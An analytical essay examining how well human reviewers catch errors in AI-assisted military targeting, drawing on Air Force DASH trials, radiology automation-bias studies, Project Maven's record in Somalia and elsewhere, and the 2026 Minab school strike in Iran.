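The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software companies and a team of military programmers get about two weeks to build tools for one step in the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The trials use simulated battles and unclassified data.

In the first trial, in April 2025, battle managers worked out which actions against something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable. The Air Force press release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) says they went through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with new software. With the software, they decided seven times faster on average. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as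 the humans alone, with errors "on par with human error". Because the managers always used the software second, some of the gain in speed may have come from practice.

The task in July 2025 was to match weapons to already identified targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines took under ten seconds to recommend something and came up with 30 times as many options as people working alone. Their accuracy was again on par with people's. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions in that hour would have left a reviewer 0.6 seconds for each.

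In practice, nobody would check every option. DefenseScoop, which visited the trial, reports in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the tools ranked their options. A battle manager could therefore look at just the first few. The relevant figure for a reviewer is then how often the top option is bad, but the Air Force's figures cover recommendations in general. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

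Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, was more cautious than the press release. He told reporters that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds while the human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle and notes that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A battle manager who knows the weapon and checks the forecast can catch that mistake quickly, but probably not by reading the plan alone.

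### Does 97% against 48% settle it?

In the third trial, held in September 2025, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote whole courses of action, such as how to carry out a long-range strike or move aircraft to another base. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. The AI took less than a minute, and the humans took about 19 minutes.

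The trial was deliberately hard on the humans, so its results may overstate how much a human reviewer would get in the way. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed it, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that he had taken them outside their normal training, given them an hour and put them under pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, which the people had to remember. The makers of the winning tool had rewritten the documents and adjusted the spreadsheets so that their software could process them.

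The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the human participants as a whole, so the best human crew may have done much better than 48%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan forces can carry out.

Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation of the plans to the Air Force, but neither account identifies the judges, defines a viable plan, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. If they knew, their opinion of AI could have affected the scores.

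The figures also do not measure what reviewers added, because the Air Force's published results compare machines with people, or people using machines with people working alone. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, which suggests that people improved them. To find out by how much, the Air Force would have to score the same plans before and after battle managers worked on them, and count both the bad plans they fixed and the good ones they made worse.

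A viable plan can also have the wrong target. The bombs in Belgrade hit the building the planners had chosen, which was the Chinese embassy. A judge who checked only the weapons, fuel and timing would have approved that plan.

Officials have described the 2026 trials in similar terms. After a larger trial in May, Ohlund said decisions were much faster, though analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a trial that ended in September, in which researchers collected data on workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led that trial for the Air Force's laboratory, said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. Operators would not necessarily use that attention to check the machine.

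### Radiologists and deliberately wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues directly tested how well radiologists check suggested readings. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. A system presented as AI suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

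The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column combines the two results for all 40 cases, 28 of which had a correct suggestion.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

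Someone with no medical training who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced radiologists scored slightly higher, and the other two groups scored lower. They followed most of the incorrect suggestions and overruled some of the correct ones.

The middle column slightly understates the catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected the AI's wrong category but then chose another wrong one counts as inaccurate. In targeting, the same doubt might have been enough to stop a strike. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice. Users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

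Dratsch and colleagues compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, which doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers with and without a commercial AI product. The readers worked in Britain's public breast-screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI, while cameras tracked their eyes.

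AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results, which appeared in July 2026. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers alone but only 39% with the AI. These were errors of omission, since the AI raised no alert and the readers looked less hard. The eye-tracking differences were in the same direction but tiny, with the average look lasting 0.54 seconds, down from 0.56.

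The AI's false alarms did less damage. Readers cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without the AI. In one published example, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI, and only two did so with it. The AI had flagged the image but given its marks scores of only 35% and 10%, which may have reassured the readers.

In targeting, a civilian whom the software wrongly recommends is like a false alarm, because the reviewer sees the recommendation and can doubt it. A school missing from the no-strike list is like a missed cancer, and being sceptical of the software's alerts won't help a reviewer who never checks for omissions.

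False alarms can still mislead beginners. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers, included scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a weak bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. With only 30 readings per group, the percentages are imprecise, but Dratsch and colleagues also found that experience protected readers, though less completely.

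Good suggestions can help by shifting attention in the same way. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports on an eye-tracking study in which AI support improved cancer detection and radiologists focused more on suspicious areas. Accurate marks save radiologists time, but they can miss a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked.

### When do two heads beat one?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments of this kind in many fields. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches, combinations were most promising in tasks where people outperform the AI, and in creating content.

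Newer trials have found that doctors with AI can do better than doctors without it and still do worse than the AI alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) tested doctors on written cases of kidney disease and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. It also cites an earlier trial by Everett and colleagues, who tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI.

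| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |

In a third trial, Goh and colleagues found no clear benefit from giving doctors the AI. The AI alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors with or without it. The difference between Everett's result and Goh's suggests that the procedure matters as well as the software, though the trials also differed in other ways.

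Overall accuracy counts every error equally, so these results don't justify dropping human review once an army's software is accurate enough. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer stops 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. The machine alone is right 90% of the time. With the reviewer, only 87% of the decisions are right, but wrong strikes fall from 100 to 40. Anyone who thinks killing a civilian is worse than letting a fighter go for a day would keep the reviewer.

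Doctors in these trials could also rely on the facts in the written case, whereas a target file may itself be wrong.

### Why a better machine can have a worse reviewer

A reviewer of accurate software is looking for rare errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. In North America, about 0.4% of women who attend breast screening have cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers as the disease becomes rarer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with more cancers in it may also subconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls an image abnormal.

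If reviewers are more likely to miss wrong recommendations when they are rare, as they are with cancers, improving the software will lower the share they catch. That comparison is an assumption. Long runs of good advice also build trust, as the previous section described, and the errors that remain may be the difficult ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

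Whether a more accurate machine lets fewer errors through depends on how many its reviewer still catches. If a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 40 wrong recommendations out of every 1,000 get through. If the army then buys a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors, 45 get through. The reviewer would have to catch more than 20% for the new machine to be an improvement. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time would be an improvement even with no reviewer, since at most 10 errors could get through.

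So the danger is greatest when the software improves moderately, especially if commanders cut review time in response. They would also struggle to notice the decline, because the refusal rate is low both when reviewers catch few errors and when the software makes few.

### Remedies, and what an army could borrow

Reviewers could commit to a judgment before they see the machine's, as the West Point cadets did. In the nephrology trial, doctors rarely abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) had trainee radiologists rate mammograms first and reconsider with AI. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed,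 the main reason was trust in the AI. The machine can therefore still sway people who commit first, but there is a record of what it changed.

In targeting, an analyst who opens Christo's file already knows that the software picked him, because only people it picks have files. To hide that, an army could mix in files on people with low scores and ask analysts to judge each person before revealing any scores. This would require more analysts, and some of them would be reading about people nobody proposes to attack.

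Many breast-screening programmes routinely have two radiologists read each mammogram, and hospitals can replace one of them with AI. The human and the AI judge separately, so neither influences the other. But they look at the same image, so the second reading adds an opinion without adding independent information. A radiologist can get independent information by ordering a biopsy, but an army may have no drone or informant available. None of these reader studies gave the second reader different data, so the argument for doing so rests on cases like Belgrade, where reviewers relied on the same wrong location.

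An army could measure how often reviewers catch errors by slipping files with known mistakes into the review queue, such as a phone that has passed to a relative or a building whose occupants have moved. Dratsch and colleagues could score their radiologists only because they knew which 12 suggestions were wrong. About 100 planted files would let the army estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points either way. To find 100 natural errors from a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, investigators would have to determine whether each of some 2,000 recommendations was correct.

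If the planted errors are frequent, reviewers will be more alert than usual and the measured rate will overstate their normal performance, although an army might keep planting errors to maintain that alertness. A planted file that slipped through to a real strike would be a catastrophe, so errors should be planted only in exercises or in a queue with no connection to weapons. Planting errors seems the most useful of these remedies for armies, because it would also show whether the others work.

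Radiologists can learn from biopsies and later scans whether they were right, which may be part of why experience helps them. Target reviewers seldom find out, so they may learn less from years in the job. Planted files could also provide some of this feedback if reviewers were told which ones they had missed.

The evidence for explanations is weaker than their popularity suggests. Dratsch proposed showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reasons, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The more thoughtful evaluation in the Israeli study supports explanations. In the second Air Force trial, the reasons some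 tools gave for their rankings made battle managers more confident, which is good only if the ranking was right. General warnings may not be enough either. In a chest X-ray study cited in the review of imaging tools, clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing the system was unreliable.

An explanation is most likely to help when it names something the reviewer can check. An analyst who sees only a confidence of 87% has nothing specific to check, but one who reads "This score depends on six calls from this phone" knows to find out who made the calls.

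The evidence for limiting workload is only indirect. The medical education review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and verification is harder for an overloaded reviewer. In the Nottingham study, readers took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds over those with none, so extra alerts take time that a busy reader may not have. These studies did not test whether capping the number of cases improves the catch rate.

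A cap would be easy to write into military orders, such as a maximum number of files per analyst per shift. It would also reduce wrong strikes simply by lowering the total number of strikes, provided the army did not add analysts. For that reason, commanders are likely to resist it more than any other remedy on the list.

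## Project Maven: civilian harm before and after its introduction

Armed forces don't publish how often human reviewers catch errors in target recommendations, so outsiders use a cruder measure and compare the number of civilians reported killed before and after targeting software is introduced. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017. This comparison is possible in Somalia because journalists know roughly when the software arrived there and Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007.

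People approved the strikes both before and after Project Maven was introduced. Comparing the two periods can therefore suggest whether civilians were safer afterward, but not how human approval affected the outcomes.

### From drone video to Maven Smart System

Maven began because the American military was filming far more drone video than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, gives the example of five people who watched the feeds all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who led the project, proposed using computer vision, which is software that learns from many images to pick out objects. The first version marked people and vehicles in the video but did not determine whether they were enemies, so it did not recommend targets.

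Cukor also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, get its coordinates and attack it. He hoped Google would build this, but Google let its Maven contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir's prototype eventually became the Maven Smart System. The system combines computer vision with other sources such as intercepted signals, and Manson says it has about 179 data feeds. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. By then it was supporting the war in Iran, and Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, says it played a part in almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there.

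According to Manson, the early detection software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The Somali figures therefore concern a crude object detector and provide little evidence about the much larger system American commands use today.

### What happened in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published jointly in November 2026, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years up to December 2017 and the two years after. According to *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset drawn from Airwars' record of these strikes, Airwars compiles that record from American and Somali news media, military statements, Amnesty International's research, responses to freedom of information requests and Somali Twitter.

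The table uses Shabibi's totals, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

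Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. By this estimate, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more frequent strikes, and about 19 came from more deaths per strike.

The higher toll per strike is also the less certain finding. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians before Maven's introduction, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five) afterward. If the risk to civilians in each strike had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four. In both periods, the strikes that harmed civilians killed between two and three people on average.

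US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia, rejected counts like these for years. In 2019 it said that none of its 110 air strikes since June 2017 had killed or injured a civilian (Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*). The Pentagon's own investigation, published by the Pulitzer Center (2023), contradicted this, finding that a 2018 attack had killed a woman and a child. By June 2026 AFRICOM had accepted six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars listed 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 people, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*.

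Airwars' figures are more believable than AFRICOM's, but they change over time. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' minimum for Somalia as 71 deaths since 2007. Shabibi's two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, all before that article appeared. Airwars has presumably added incidents since then or changed how it grades them. A revision that added more deaths to one period than to the other would change the comparison.

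Some of the strikes are also hard to attribute. *Appendix A* found 329 likely American strikes in Airwars' record, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". Airwars attributes 64 strikes to American forces over nearly the same period. If another country carried out some of those 64, the "before" column includes strikes that were not American.

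The date used to separate the two periods also matters because the numbers are small. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* lists a strike on 6 December 2017 that Amnesty said killed five civilians. AFRICOM rejected the allegation. The five alleged deaths are a fifth of the earlier total, and they fall before or after Maven's introduction depending on which day in December the software arrived.

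### The rules changed first

Eight months before Maven reached Somalia, President Trump's administration declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The target also had to pose a threat to the United States. Afterwards, AFRICOM could attack anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, with less vetting by other agencies (The Nation's *Death From Above*). Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and mentions greater use of private contractors.

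Human review became weaker in 2017. Fewer people outside the command looked at each target, the person approving it could be more junior, and the standard of proof was lower. Each of these changes could increase civilian deaths without any software. The Somali record is therefore at least as relevant to the effect of looser review as to the effect of AI, though nobody can separate the two using the published totals.

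The pace of strikes had also risen before Maven could have affected it. In a report now archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before. Maven was introduced only in the last few weeks of that year.

The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by three-quarters under Biden, even though Maven was improving and spreading through the American commands. The number of strikes seems to have depended mainly on what each president wanted, although better software may have made it easier to carry out more of them when ordered.

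Airwars could use its existing records to run a fairer test than Shabibi's published comparison. From April to early December 2017, American forces worked under the looser rules but without Maven. Shabibi's "before" period combines those eight months with about 16 months under the strict rules. Comparing only those eight months with the months after December would hold the rules roughly constant. If civilian harm per strike was already as high in the summer of 2017 as in 2018, the looser rules would be a more likely cause than Maven. The eight months may include too few strikes for a firm answer.

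### Were the analysts even using it?

Maven's arrival at Baledogle, the Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed, did not mean that it influenced strikes. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes her remark that the software "may as well have been in a closet". In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off as it found an object and lost it again. It also marked everything it could find. The analysts found this distracting and quickly stopped using it.

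Maven's team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Analysts gradually started using the software again. The "after" period therefore includes some months in which Maven was installed but switched off, and nobody has published when analysts turned it back on or which strikes Maven contributed to. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

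The early software was also inaccurate. According to Kraus, its detections were wrong more than half the time. Shabibi cites an accuracy below 30% in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Shabibi's figures are not specific to Somalia, the source of the drone footage on which Maven's models were first trained. Detection errors don't translate directly into wrong strikes, because an analyst looking at the same video may see at once that what the software marked as a person is a bush.

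It is hard to tell from drone video whether a man in a field belongs to al-Shabaab, and more accurate object detection would not have answered that question.

Somalia was an unusual place to test Maven. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose it partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because a team member knew a commander there. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described the country to her as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. A military that tests software where it expects the least scrutiny may also be less careful with its strikes there.

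### The vehicle at Barisha

There is a public account of Maven's role in one strike in Syria. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing both of Barakat's friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

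Shabibi bases the account on Manson's book and Barakat's interview with NPR, the American public broadcaster. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so officially there was no misidentification. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classifies the evidence as press reporting only.

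If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander, who was supposed to catch any mistake, then had to decide whether the people in it were a threat to the raid, and he appears to have judged wrongly. Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which gives the software too much of the responsibility.

The software may still have changed the outcome. Without it, the soldiers might not have noticed the men driving past, or might have spotted the vehicle later and closer, with even less time to decide. A better detector would have found the same vehicle, perhaps sooner. But to stop the attack, the commander needed to know who was inside, or at least have a reason to think they were farm workers. Nothing in the public account suggests that he had that information or time to get it.

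Maven's supporters cite a similar story from Somalia as a success. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. This won over some of the project's sceptics, because a hidden gunman could have killed American soldiers. But the same ability exposes a civilian to attack when soldiers assume that anyone near a raid is a fighter.

Supporters also cite a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians during the American withdrawal from Kabul, though Maven had no part in it. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team argued the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is possible, since software can detect a person entering the picture whom a tired analyst overlooks. But nobody has shown that Maven would have detected anything in that video that could have stopped the strike, or that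 the people in charge would have acted on it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm in Somalia.

### Yemen's two campaigns

Civilian harm appears to differ far more between two American campaigns in Yemen. Unconfirmed figures attributed to Airwars show at least 238 civilians killed in about 339 strikes in the 2025 campaign, compared with 21 killed in 931 strikes in 2024 and early 2025. If these figures are correct, the later campaign killed about 70 civilians per 100 strikes and the earlier one about two, a thirtyfold difference.

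Software is unlikely to explain a change that large in about a year. Maven had been spreading through the American military since 2022, so commanders in both campaigns probably had access to it. If so, the later campaign's higher toll must be largely due to something else, unless commanders began using the software very differently.

The rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm to civilians commanders may accept may help explain the civilian toll. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, supported by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, of 884 air operations in those four countries between 2007 and May 2025. The investigators linked the toll to these rules. In the first months of Trump's second term, the operations they covered killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president they examined. This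 ratio does not depend on the number of strikes, so it supports the idea that something besides the pace of strikes had changed. However, it covers all four countries and depends on how the investigators distinguished civilians from combatants.

The choice of targets could explain much of the rest. A port, a factory or a commander's home has many more people around it than a missile launcher in open country, and two or three very deadly strikes could account for much of the total of 238. Timing also matters. The investigation found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties, and such attacks can catch whole families at home, as in Gaza.

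The two strike counts may also use different definitions of a strike. If one source counts each bomb and the other counts each attack on a site, deaths per strike will differ even when the bombing is identical. To determine whether Maven contributed to the difference, researchers would need to know which targets it proposed in each campaign, what reviewers knew about those targets and how many they rejected.

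### Twenty people doing the work of two thousand

The best-known claim in Maven's favour is that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000. This is plausible because much of the older work was moving information between systems that could not exchange it. Manson describes Cukor in Afghanistan struggling to track roadside bombs with analogue records and outdated programs. Software can replace hundreds of people doing this kind of work without removing anyone who checks targets.

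The staffing claim is only about output per person. Suppose each cell produces 1,000 targets, and 50 of the large cell's targets are wrong, compared with 150 of the small cell's. The small cell has matched the large one's output but made three times as many mistakes. The staffing claim would be equally true if the error counts were reversed.

Cutting the staff reduces the time available for each target. If a cell has to handle 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day, 2,000 people have 16 hours of staff time for each one, while 20 people have just under ten minutes, including any search for independent information. An army could keep the software and assign some of the other 1,980 people to checking. Assigning 200 of them, a tenth of the old staff, would add more than an hour and a half per target.

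In the war in Ukraine, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian targets and passed their approximate locations to the Ukrainians, who decided whether to attack. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest, about one every five and a half minutes around the clock. One officer described to Manson how quickly he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right every time, since a Russian tank is much easier to recognise in a satellite image than a member of al-Shabaab. Inserting deliberate errors, as the mammography experiments did, would show whether a cell of 20 catches as many wrong targets as a conventional cell.

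## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026

The American military used the Maven Smart System on a far larger scale in Iran than it had used the early detection software in Somalia. On the first morning of the war, 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a southern Iranian city near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The main American targeting database still listed the school as a Guard facility.

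The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources were directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and said there were limits on what they could share. Such sources may also have views on who or what is to blame. An officer might prefer to blame a database or a staffing cut, for example, while a software company would rather blame the officers.

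### The morning and the death toll

28 February 2026 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close. Airwars (2026) quotes a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16. She said the second hit the building less than a minute later.

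Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk long-range cruise missiles, while Iran's education ministry reported three strikes. Other missiles hit the base next door. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images with signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres.

Reported death tolls differ. The Intercept (2026) gave one of the highest, at least 175, in March. Iranian state media settled on 168, and the number became a national symbol that the football team wore on pins at the World Cup. In April, Minab county's prosecutor lowered the total to 156.

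| Source | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Education ministry official, 1 March | 149 students | 149 |
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | – |
| The Intercept, March | at least 175 | most |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | more than 150 | about 120 |

The lower figures are better supported. Early totals were rough because about 40% of the bodies could not at first be identified. The prosecutor's count followed DNA testing, and it was lower even though the government had an interest in a higher number. Airwars reached a similar total by collecting names and checking them against independent sources, although one passage in its record still gives an apparently older minimum of 152 dead, including 117 children.

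The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls. In the first week, however, it was widely called a girls' school, and an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* doubted the Iranian figures, partly because locals spoke of 65 dead boys. Caution was reasonable then, because only the Iranian authorities had given a total.

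### What the satellite images showed

The school had been separate from the base for about a decade. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that Amnesty International dated the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. In commercial satellite images that Bloomberg examined, the walls and separate entrances appear finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

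The analysts who maintained the record on this site were the first people who could have prevented the strike, by changing one entry. A recent photograph could have shown them why the change was needed.

At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets. Accounts differ on what the analyst had understood. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about modifications to the site, while an official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A remark about new walls should have led someone to check the site again, but a note that children were studying there should have put the building on the no-strike list.

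It is unclear whether the analyst could edit the main database or knew that the note would not reach it. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The Chinese embassy's address in Belgrade had also not been updated.

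### How the school reached the first day's list

In late February the Pentagon was looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the list because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States was responsible for strikes in southern Iran, including those on naval targets, while Israel attacked missile sites in the west, according to Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

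An official told The Intercept that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. According to The Washington Post (2026), officials thought the building was an arms depot. Two Israeli officials told the newspaper that nobody had discussed this target with Israel's army beforehand. Israel keeps its own files on Iran, so discussing the target might have helped, but nobody has reported what those files contained.

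In this campaign, the Pentagon used Maven after the first intelligence and before the later reviews. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports senior officials' statements that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes working out how each one serves the operation's aims, had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took minutes with Maven.

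The Minab site was still classified as a Guard facility when it was entered into the system with other potential targets. The system recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

No public evidence shows that AI selected the school. The military had classified the site as a Guard facility years earlier, and it was already a potential target when it entered Maven. Bloomberg's account does not make clear whether the software or staff moved it up the list. Even if the software did, a clerk could have produced the same result from the same entry by filtering a spreadsheet for Guard naval sites.

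Some early coverage focused on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of Maven. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither report says that Claude proposed the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role.

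NDTV's headline, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, goes further than Bloomberg's sources did. The same article mentions that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what part Maven had played in identifying the school. The Pentagon refused to answer publicly, citing its investigation. The Pentagon can probably determine Maven's role, because staff documented every step of the approval.

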